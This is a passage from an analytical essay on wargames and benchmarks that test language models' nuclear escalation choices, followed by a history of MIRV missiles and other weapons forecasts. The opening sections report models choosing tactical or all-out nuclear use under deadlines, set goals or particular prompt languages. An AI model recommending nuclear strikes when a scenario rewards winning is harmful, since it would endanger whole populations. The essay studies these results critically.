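The last row represents three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, but the game included random accidents that could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and these escalated its choices to all-out war.

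No model chose one of the eight options for making concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules partly explain it, because they gave a model that was trying to win good reason to escalate and no reason to concede. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon.

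Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the "tactical use" level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne suggests that its safety training makes it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this reluctance. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

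### How much depends on the question

League and Dawson expected similar escalation when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one country received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still avoided war. They used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

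This test had only a few runs of each version. Unlike in Payne's test, the players initially had no set goal and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only these two features. The experiment would cost little, and until someone runs it, it is too early to treat escalation in these games as an established property of the models.

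A much larger study came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and put each resulting question to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about crises, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, they chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but every model chose to use it in less than 2 percent.

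The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models advising North Korea chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for those advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. They had no human answers for comparison, so the study shows how the models differ from one another but not whether they are more aggressive than officials would be.

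Language can have an even larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason entirely in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while adding one to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 percent. A ministry that tested only one of these versions could have judged the model very restrained or very dangerous, depending on which version it used.

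GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A contest of up to 40 turns | Reached "tactical use" in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | A contest that ends after 12 to 20 turns | Reached "tactical use" in 8 of 8 |
| Touchent | One decision, with victory guaranteed and no retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on scenario and language |
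| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a described crisis, with no score | Chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |

Part of the contrast comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rate per game can therefore be much higher than the rate per answer even when the players behave in the same way. This difference in measurement cannot explain Touchent's result, however, which also came from single decisions. In that study, the prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and launching was the only certain way to do so.

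These comparisons support League and Dawson's suspicion that the goal drives much of the escalation. The model matters too, since one model chose nuclear options almost three times as often as another when given the same questions. Panda and Reddie offer a third explanation, that the published literature on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

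Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the simulated world. The risk is greater with a new weapon, because the weapon has no history and the model may reproduce that of one that is only superficially similar.

### What the Hamburg experts expected

In one of the broadest scoring exercises, the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg asked 30 experts about 12 technologies, including hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons, synthetic biology and four military uses of AI (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022, *Negative Multiplicity*). The experts estimated how mature each technology would be in the United States, Russia and China by 2030 and 2040. They then scored its likely effects on arms-race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles from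 zero ("to no extent") to five ("to a very high extent"). Many questions came in pairs, one about positive effects and one about negative effects, so an expert could record that a technology would have both.

The experts expected all 12 technologies to be usable on the battlefield by 2040 and the net effect of each to be negative. They thought that AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare would weaken arms-race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles. The exception was AI for command, intelligence and surveillance, which they expected to strengthen both kinds of stability, because leaders would understand their situation better, but still to weaken humanitarian principles.

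The submarine tracker belongs in that last category, yet it could make a rival fear for its second-strike capability. Scores for a broad category can therefore mislead an assessor about a particular system. The scores are more useful for deciding what to examine. Favaro and colleagues used an algorithm to group the technologies by expected effect, and the most harmful group contained technologies with little or nothing technical in common. A ministry that gives each technology to a separate office may miss that their expected effects are similar.

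Fewer experts answered each question than the total number suggests. They could skip questions, and Favaro and colleagues looked for people who felt able to judge at least five of the 12 technologies. The survey produced about 8,000 scores, or roughly 14 per question.

The spread of those answers matters as much as the average. An average of 2.5 could mean that everyone expected a moderate effect, or that half expected none and half a very large one. In the second case, a ministry would need to investigate the disagreement rather than treat the average as a forecast. Favaro and colleagues used the standard deviation to measure disagreement about the technologies' maturity, but their summary table records only whether each technology would strengthen or weaken stability.

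It is too early to judge most of the forecasts, which run to 2030 and 2040. Predictions about maturity will be fairly easy to check because the scale has definite stages, such as a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment. Stability scores will be much harder to check because no later event corresponds to a three out of five. The experts answered in autumn 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so a ministry would want new scores before relying on the forecasts.

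### How far to trust the results

Game designers often reply to such criticism that games are meant to show what could happen and how players reason, not to estimate probabilities. Panda and Reddie take roughly this view of human games. It is a good reply, because assessors can learn these things from a single game. If players on the rival's side mistake a submarine hunt for the start of a nuclear attack, assessors learn that the mistake is possible and can ask the players what led to it.

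The same reply rules out some uses of these results. Twenty games out of 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 76 to nearly 100 percent, but that range applies only to repetitions of the same game with the same models, not to how often real crises would turn nuclear. Running more games would not fix this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing meat while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, where even a hundred weighings give a precise but wrong answer.

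Human players have biases of their own. They know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games encourage players to act when real leaders might wait. Panda and Reddie consider games between language models a poor guide to human leaders, because wargaming exists to study human thinking. League and Dawson reply that future decision-makers may be teams of people and AI, in which case the model's habits also need studying. Each position seems right for a different kind of system. Testing the submarine tracker mainly requires people who think like the rival's leaders, while testing an AI adviser requires the adviser and the officers who would use it.

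Agreement between different methods strengthens a finding more than many additional runs of one method. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports on hundreds of simulated runs in which nuclear first use tended to occur when a country was about to lose a regional conventional war, well before national collapse. The same researcher had reached similar conclusions through tabletop exercises. That makes the finding more credible, though one person's assumptions may have shaped both sets of results.

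The sponsor's choice of scenario can determine the result of a wargame. The tracker's sponsor could give the rival plenty of mobile missiles on land, so that losing its submarines would hardly matter, or end the game before the rival had time to rearm. Each choice would be defensible, but together they would make the tracker look harmless. An opponent of the programme could make the tracker look dangerous by giving the rival four old submarines and nothing else.

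### A test plan for the submarine tracker

The ministry should write down the tests and the consequences of each result before the first game. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Test | Design | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scoring | Twenty specialists, half of them on the rival's navy and politics, score each link in the causal chain and give reasons | If the middle half of the scores for a link spans more than two points out of five, the ministry treats the link as unknown and tests it in the human games |
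| Language models | Three models in fixed versions play with and without the tracker, with and without a set goal, with menus and free moves, and in two languages | No result approves or stops the tracker, but any new route to escalation that specialists find plausible goes into the human games |
| Human games | Forty games with the tracker and 40 without it, with specialists playing the rival | If the share in which the rival prepares to launch on warning rises by at least 20 percentage points, the ministry does not field the tracker without limits that the rival can verify |
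| Officer experiment | Two hundred officers assess the tracker's reports, some of which contain a planted false contact | If more than 10 percent pass on the false contact unchecked, every report needs confirmation from an independent source |

If the true share rose from 30 to 60 percent, the rule for the human games would detect the rise about 85 percent of the time. If the tracker made no difference, the rule would still lead the ministry to restrict it about 3 percent of the time. A smaller observed rise would not show that the tracker has no effect, because 80 games can easily miss a true increase of 15 points. In that case the ministry would have to rely on the reasons the players gave, and it should note this in its record. If it can run only five or six games, it should drop the numerical rule and use the games to look for reactions that the assessors had not thought of.

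People outside the programme should write the scenarios and choose the players, just as they should make the judgements in the assessment itself. At least one scenario should assume the tracker performs as the rival might imagine it does.

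## Multiple-warhead missiles: consequences foreseen and accepted

The test plan for the submarine tracker works only if the ministry acts on a bad result. In the 1960s, American officials had warnings that amounted to a bad result for multiple-warhead missiles, but they deployed them anyway. Scientists, diplomats and members of Congress had said the missiles would make striking first more advantageous, multiply the number of nuclear warheads and favour the Soviet Union once it caught up.

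The new missiles carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each hit a different target. After the main rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring stage releases the warheads one at a time on separate paths. An older design, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), dropped a cluster of warheads on one target. Satellite photographs of a missile silo do not show how many warheads the missile carries.

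### Why the United States wanted MIRVs

MIRVs were attractive because they covered more targets, cost less than extra missiles and could get past missile defences. The last of these is the usual explanation for their development. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence system around Moscow, known in the West as Galosh, whose interceptors carried large warheads that might destroy several incoming objects with one explosion. Attacking warheads spread widely through space would use up the interceptors.

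But the wish to hit more targets came earlier. Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* quotes the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, who told the Senate in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more aim points than they had missiles. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators in March 1969 that Congress had paid for work on MIRVs before the United States knew about Galosh.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary when development began in 1964, cared most about cost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted many more missiles and a missile defence. With MIRVs, he could cover more targets while refusing the extra missiles, and he could argue that no missile defence could work. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes McNamara as an opponent of the programme by 1967. That is hard to reconcile with his interview in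 *Life* magazine that September, in which he revealed MIRVs to the public and praised a "major new technological advance".

It matters whether MIRVs were first meant to defeat missile defences or to hit more targets, because only the first purpose depends on the other side having defences. The United States kept deploying MIRVs after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences in 1972. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, finds it odd that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate in 1974 that America would not deploy them if the Soviet Union had no missile defence.

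### The first-strike arithmetic

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos and no other nuclear weapons, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it targets. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys 800 silos. The victim has 200 missiles left and the attacker has none. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* explains that neither side wants to begin because the attacker runs out of weapons first.

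If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can put two on each silo by firing 667 missiles. The chance that a silo survives both is 0.2², or 4 percent, so the victim has about 40 missiles left and the attacker has 333.

| Warheads on each missile | Warheads sent to each silo | Missiles fired | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
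| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 | 334 | 666 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 2 | 667 | 333 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 8 | 24 |

Both countries can do this calculation, so each knows that whichever fires first could end a crisis with 333 missiles against the other's 40. This is dangerous even if neither country wants a war.

*Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) traces this reasoning to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon. The scientists looked at the exchange ratio, the number of enemy missiles destroyed for each missile fired. In the example, the ratio is 0.8 with one warhead per missile and as high as 2.4 with three.

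The result depends on several assumptions:

- The 80 percent covers everything that can go wrong, from a failed launch to a near miss. At 50 percent, two warheads per silo would leave the victim 250 missiles against the attacker's 333, a much smaller advantage.
- The two warheads fail independently. If all the failures were failed launches and both warheads came from the same missile, 200 silos would survive instead of 40. Planners can avoid this by aiming warheads from different missiles at each silo.
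- The first explosion does not destroy or deflect the second warhead. Leitenberg notes that for some years planners did not properly appreciate this effect, known as fratricide.
- The victim waits. If it launches while the attack is in flight, the warheads hit empty silos.

Early MIRVs fell short of the example. Leitenberg cites a calculation in which a 50-kiloton warhead, accurate to about an eighth of a mile, has a 62 percent chance of destroying a moderately hardened silo, and three such warheads have a 95 percent chance. The Soviet Union later made its silos much harder, but accuracy was also improving, and witnesses in Congress generally agreed that the attacker would eventually have the advantage.

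Submarines change the result far more than any of these details. If the victim also has 400 missiles at sea that the attacker cannot find, it has 440 left after the attack instead of 40 and can still devastate the attacker. Putting MIRVs on those submarines strengthens the victim's retaliation without making the victim more vulnerable, which is why Potter thought sea-based MIRVs might help stability.

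This protection was unequal. By Potter's figures, submarine-launched missiles made up 29 percent of America's long-range missiles and bombers in 1969 but only 14 percent of the Soviet Union's, and about three-quarters of the Soviet force was land-based missiles. Soviet leaders therefore had more reason to fear American MIRVs than American leaders had to fear Soviet ones.

### The 1969 hearings

A House subcommittee held hearings on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in July and August 1969, when 113 members of the House had sponsored resolutions for a joint American and Soviet freeze on testing and deployment. The 15 witnesses were six members of Congress, six outside experts and three officials. The subcommittee's report, published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), shows that critics objected to MIRVs because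 they believed the missiles would work too well.

The critics argued that MIRVs were unnecessary, because existing American missiles could already overwhelm the Soviet defences. They said that if those defences grew, the United States would have time to respond in less provocative ways, such as hardening its silos or building more submarines. They also thought MIRVs were dangerous, because they would quickly increase the number of warheads severalfold, tempt each side to strike first in a crisis and push both towards firing on warning. Finally, they argued that MIRVs would make arms control much harder, since nobody could count the warheads without opening the missiles.

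Some witnesses also argued that restraint served American interests. Soviet rockets were larger than American ones and could carry more or heavier warheads, so if both countries equipped their whole forces with MIRVs, the Soviet Union would end up ahead despite America's technical lead.

Foster replied that stability depends on being able to survive an attack and get through the other side's defences, and that the ability to destroy or intercept the opponent's missiles undermines it. He therefore called American MIRVs stabilising, because they would get through Soviet defences, and Soviet MIRVs on the big SS-9 missile destabilising, because they could destroy American silos. Officials argued that American warheads were too small to destroy Soviet silos.

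This argument was coherent, but it required the Soviet Union to believe that American warheads would stay inaccurate, and the Soviets had little reason to believe that. According to Leitenberg, the Navy's instructions for its Poseidon submarine missile had included a capability against hardened targets since 1964. In spring 1968 Foster himself had told Congress that better accuracy was giving Poseidon a "rather effective damage limiting capability", meaning the ability to destroy Soviet weapons before they are launched. In April 1969, three months before the hearings began, Laird had asked for money to improve that accuracy further. Several witnesses pointed out how this would look to a Soviet planner.

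The hearings also established a deadline. Satellites, ships and radars could observe flight tests, but not what was inside a deployed missile. Once either side had tested enough to trust its MIRVs, the other would have to assume that it was deploying them. The subcommittee called this the "point of no return" but found no firm evidence that either country had reached it. The American tests, it noted, were due to end in June 1970.

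The subcommittee concluded that MIRVs might increase the temptation to strike first and could set off a costly arms race. It urged the government to give high priority to a freeze in the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. But it declined to back the resolutions because it thought they would not help much and might hinder negotiations. Although it had identified the deadline for acting, it left the decision to officials who had just told it that American MIRVs were stabilising.

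### How the attempt to ban them failed

Gerard Smith had been making the critics' case inside the government since May. He ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation at SALT. His proposal, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen the number of missile launchers on both sides and banned MIRVs and missile defences. He warned in June that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

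Kieninger's archival research shows that the warnings were specific. In June 1969, a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reported the agency's forecast that Soviet SS-9s could carry eight warheads each by 1978. Four hundred of these missiles could then aim 3,200 accurate warheads at about 1,000 American Minuteman silos. Two of Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's plan, and that month even Laird acknowledged that a ban was in America's interest. By September he had changed his mind, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough.

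Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep America's technological lead. When Senator Edward Brooke called for a moratorium on tests, Kissinger told Nixon that a moratorium would tie his hands. When exploratory talks opened in November, Nixon did not allow Smith to propose a ban on MIRVs or even to explore Soviet views on them. The Soviet delegation did not raise the subject either.

In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the White House finally proposed a MIRV ban that it expected the Soviet Union to reject. The ban covered testing and deployment but not production, and required inspectors to visit missile sites. The United States had already tested its MIRVs and could have kept stockpiling them, while the Soviet Union could not have finished developing its own. Soviet negotiators countered with an unverifiable ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing. In his memoir, which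 Krepon quotes, Smith calls this an "ingenious and disingenuous MIRV mismatch" and says that cynics might suspect the two sides of cooperating.

The demand for inspections had some basis, because witnesses at the hearings had described ways to disguise a test, such as releasing only one warhead or surrounding the warheads with material that confuses radar. But the State Department, Kissinger's scientific advisers and an advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran of several administrations, all believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. McCloy wrote to Nixon in June 1970 that the proposal almost ensured a new round of competition and that a ban probably could not be negotiated later.

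The United States deployed MIRVs on Minuteman III missiles in 1970 and on Poseidon missiles in 1971. The first SALT agreement, signed in May 1972, limited launchers but not MIRVs. Kissinger assured senators that America would keep its lead in warheads for the agreement's five-year term even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

He was much less confident by the following March. Unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem", he told the new head of the SALT delegation, and even equal numbers would make it "a first strike world again". The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and started deploying them in 1974 or 1975. By then Kissinger had tried to persuade the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to freeze tests of land-based MIRVs, which would have let the United States keep its own. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately admitted that the American position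 was so cynical it embarrassed him.

The predictions from 1969 hold up well, though not perfectly.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The number of warheads would multiply | Both arsenals eventually passed 10,000 |
| Larger rockets would favour the Soviet Union | The SS-9 never carried MIRVs, but its successor, the SS-18, had a version with eight to ten from 1976 |
| Silo missiles would become vulnerable | American officials came to fear this, though submarines kept retaliation possible |
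| Each side would be more tempted to strike first | Neither did, so the prediction is hard to test |
| Limits would be almost impossible to verify after testing | Too pessimistic: the two sides agreed in 1974 on a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, and American negotiators proposed counting every missile of a type that had been tested with them |

### Did the officials know?

After the 1974 ceiling was negotiated at Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, rejects this account in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He argues that Kissinger and every other key participant knew MIRVs would bring more warheads, vulnerable silos and a faster arms race, and that they found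 these risks more acceptable than going without MIRVs.

The documents mostly support Krepon. The forecast of 3,200 Soviet warheads was addressed to Kissinger, and in the same month he told Nixon that signs of a Soviet MIRV programme were a "massive problem" because they strengthened the case for a ban. His confidence in 1972 suggests that he understood the argument but expected America's lead to last long enough for it not to matter. He may have sincerely regretted giving the warnings too little weight, but he could not fairly claim that nobody had thought the matter through.

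Laird never recanted his support for MIRVs. In a 1985 essay that Krepon quotes, he defended them as a hedge against Soviet defences, a way to have more warheads survive a first strike and a relatively cheap way to modernise when many in Congress were hostile to defence spending. Kissinger similarly called them a counterweight to the 200 to 300 missiles the Soviet Union was building each year.

Laird's point about surviving warheads is correct as long as only one side has MIRVs. In the earlier example, a country with three warheads on each missile would have 600 left after an attack by 1,000 single-warhead missiles, compared with 200 if it had kept single warheads. If the attacker also has MIRVs, the victim has only 120 left. The benefit on land therefore lasted only until the Soviet Union caught up, as the critics had said. Because the benefit at sea was permanent, the administration could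 have put MIRVs on submarines alone and kept most of the benefit Laird described, though Soviet planners might still have worried about Poseidon's accuracy.

### Could anyone have stopped them?

The physicist Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, concluded in 1972 that an administrative decision probably could not have stopped the development of MIRVs, because several military requirements had led to separate lines of work. Engineers developing a rocket stage that could launch several satellites had also produced similar technology.

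Leitenberg thinks this confuses development with deployment. The satellite work made MIRVs easier to build, but the Pentagon built them because it wanted to hit more targets, and deploying them required a separate, very visible political decision. His objection is convincing with regard to deployment. The Soviet Union had released a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite in its early Venus missions, but this did not lead it to MIRVs at the time.

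William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I and thought it damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a ban and sharp limits on missile defence past the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. Krepon replies that the two men were willing to offend hawks over China and missile defence, so domestic politics cannot be the main explanation for the refusal. No one knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's plan, because Nixon never let him present it.

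Potter questioned a different assumption, that the chance for a ban had disappeared once the tests were over. In 1977 he proposed ending flight tests of land-based missiles with MIRVs. Without further tests, commanders would gradually lose confidence in a missile, especially in its accuracy, and would want to replace it. The US Air Force was then planning about seven confidence tests of Minuteman III a year, and it had told Congress that cutting its missile launches to between five and ten a year would reduce its confidence in the missiles' reliability. Other countries could observe such tests without inspectors. But Potter doubted that a ban was politically attainable, because the armed services would resist giving up missiles that worked.

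### The dispute over action and reaction

Critics of MIRVs relied on a general theory of arms races that McNamara stated in 1967: a nuclear build-up on either side will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". If that is right, a country that limits its own build-up will also slow its rival's.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that generally favours nuclear modernisation, disputes this. In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) accept that the superpowers influenced each other, but deny that the United States usually led or that its restraint would have produced Soviet restraint. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." American defence spending fell by 38 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while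 the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces.

They also argue that restraint can provoke a build-up. When McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman silos, he gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets. Agreements that limited launchers instead of warheads then encouraged the Soviet Union to put many warheads on each large missile. Smith had predicted much the same effect, but he concluded instead that the agreement should cover MIRVs too.

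MIRVs are not one of the book's case studies, and they fit its argument only in part. The American programme began before the United States knew about Galosh, so it was not simply a reaction to Soviet defences. But the freeze on silos is a poor example of restraint. McNamara could accept it because MIRVs would multiply the warheads, and by June 1972 the White House counted about 5,900 warheads on the 1,710 missiles that SALT I allowed. Falling budgets are also weak evidence of restraint, since Laird valued MIRVs because they were cheap.

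A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite, found that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, while the size of its build-up came mainly from the needs of its own defence industry. If so, American restraint might have delayed Soviet MIRVs without reducing the number of Soviet missiles, but missiles with one warhead each would have been less dangerous to American silos.

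Later experience gives the sceptics some support. According to Peterson (2016), in *The Second Coming of MIRVs*, the Obama administration cut the Minuteman III from as many as three warheads to one to reduce incentives to strike first. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told the institute that Moscow did not follow America's example. The Stimson Center's *China's Deployment of MIRVs Risks Ratcheting Up Nuclear Competition in Asia* reports that China was meanwhile putting multiple warheads on its DF-5B. This is good evidence against expecting rivals to copy one country's restraint. It is less relevant to the mutual test ban that the House subcommittee and most of its witnesses wanted in 1969, since they had explicitly rejected giving up MIRVs unilaterally.

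### Which part of responsible innovation failed

The consequences of multiple-warhead missiles were foreseen unusually well. Scientists had described the first-strike problem by 1962, eight years before deployment, and the forecast that a heavy Soviet missile would carry eight warheads by 1978 came true two years early. Kieninger thinks that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme. If so, their mistake is harder to excuse because, as Leitenberg reports, the United States had expected the first Soviet MIRVs to appear in 1971, at least three years earlier than they did.

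Inclusion failed early on, when the main development decisions were made. The programme was so secret that few arms control specialists knew about it before 1964. Potter cites the historian Ted Greenwood's finding that as late as 1965 almost everyone who did know thought MIRVs would help arms control by making extra missiles unnecessary. By 1969 this had largely changed, and the president was hearing objections from his chief negotiator, senior scientists and a large group in Congress. The important exception was the Soviet Union, whose views Nixon had told his delegation not to explore.

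The decisive failure was in responsiveness. Nixon did not have to accept the critics' forecast, and a government facing hundreds of new Soviet missiles a year had serious reasons to want more warheads. But he adjusted almost nothing, although he had options between a complete ban and full deployment, including a pause in testing while the two sides talked. The MIRV programme had no checkpoint like the one that kept the SPICE balloon from flying until its funder had an answer about what it was for. By June 1969 the programme had made seven flight tests of land-based missiles and had 21 more scheduled over the next year. While Congress and the administration argued about a ban, each test brought them closer to the point at which a ban would no longer work.

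Congress did change the programme when it used its control of funding. Under pressure from the Senate, the administration withdrew Laird's 1969 request for a more accurate Poseidon, and Congress removed the funds when he asked again the following year. But the delay was short. In September 1971 the administration approved the programme that became the Trident I submarine missile, with a new guidance system and better accuracy, and by mid-1973 Schlesinger had started further work on accuracy.

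## Foresight about other weapons: successes, omissions and false alarms

Nixon and Kissinger deployed MIRVs despite having good forecasts of their effects. Other governments have worked from worse forecasts, ignored good ones or, occasionally, acted on a warning in time. The table compares six cases.

| Weapon | What people predicted | Who predicted it | Who could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
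| Atomic bomb | An arms race, with rivals catching up in three or four years | Scientists in the American bomb project, 1945 | The US president and secretary of war | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Aircraft carrier | Massed aircraft from ships could cripple a fleet in harbour | British naval staff, 1917 | The Admiralty and the new air force | Britain lost its lead to the United States and Japan |
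| Missile defence | It would not protect cities and would lead to more missiles | Garwin and Bethe, 1968 | The American and Soviet governments | A treaty limited defences from 1972 to 2002 |
| Blinding lasers | Armies would permanently blind soldiers | Sweden and the Red Cross, from the 1980s | States negotiating in Geneva and Vienna | States banned them in 1995, before wide use |
| Armed drones | They would spread and make leaders readier to use force | Arms control specialists | Mainly the exporting states | Both happened, but the incidents tend to escalate less |
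| Nuclear weapons in more countries | 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s | President Kennedy, 1963 | The nuclear powers and their allies | Six or seven by 1975, nine today |

### The atomic bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project wrote to the government about what would follow if it used the bomb. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, considered three ways the United States might stay safe without an international agreement, and rejected them all:

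- Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because scientists in other countries, including the Soviet Union, already understood the basic physics.
- Controlling the world's uranium would fail, because a country with a fifth of the earth's land was very likely to have some of its own.
- A larger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack, because a rival that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first.

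The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw even.

They therefore advised against a surprise attack on Japan. If international control was achievable, the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control was not achievable, the government should generally delay even a demonstration, because other countries would join the race more slowly while they did not know whether such a bomb worked.

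Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, falsely told him that Stimson was away. A committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note to the report, objecting that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) describes him responding to it by asking four senior physicists, including Compton, for their view.

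The argument certainly reached those four. In their reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) summarised the case for a demonstration but could propose none likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and asking how to cooperate. President Truman gave Stalin only a vague hint in July, so he did not fully follow the advice of even the scientists who agreed with him about using the bomb on Japan.

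The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and very close to the prediction. The longer forecast was less accurate. The Soviet arsenal did not match the American one in size until the late 1970s, and the surprise attack that Franck and colleagues feared never came. They assumed the United States would struggle to retaliate because it would have to deliver its bombs by air, and they did not foresee missile submarines. It is also much less certain that a demonstration would have prevented the arms race. Soviet spies had already penetrated the American project, and Stalin might have wanted a bomb whatever the United States did with its own.

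Government forecasters did worse despite having more information. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) recounts that CIA analysts in 1946 expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test.

The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. Franck's group had made a better guess from the size of the country alone. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody needed so much of it for anything else. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be producing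 up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys.

### The aircraft carrier

The British navy showed more foresight about carriers during the First World War than it did later, when it treated them as scouts for its battleships. Hobbs (2005), in *An Attack by Torpedo Planes on the High Seas Fleet*, describes a plan that Admiral David Beatty sent to the Admiralty in September 1917. At least 121 torpedo aircraft would take off in waves of 40 from eight converted merchant ships and attack the German fleet in harbour. The Admiralty liked the idea and ordered 100 aircraft, but would not spare the ships. By autumn 1918, the navy had enough carriers for an attack about half that size, but the war ended before it could launch one.

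Britain carried out such an attack on the Italian fleet at Taranto in 1940, and Japan did the same to the Americans at Pearl Harbor a year later. Hobbs believes that a British naval air mission revealed the 1918 plans to the Japanese after the First World War, which would mean that Britain helped teach a future enemy the carrier's most important use.

Britain's carrier aviation declined in large part because the navy lost the officers who supported carrier strikes. The naval aviators who had experimented with these strikes moved as a group to the new Royal Air Force, where careers depended on a belief in strategic bombing, according to van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*. Officers who stayed in the navy wanted aircraft to find the enemy and direct the battleships' guns, and they were too sure of this plan to test others. Benbow (2017), in *British naval aviation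 in World War II*, also blames tight budgets and an unclear national strategy.

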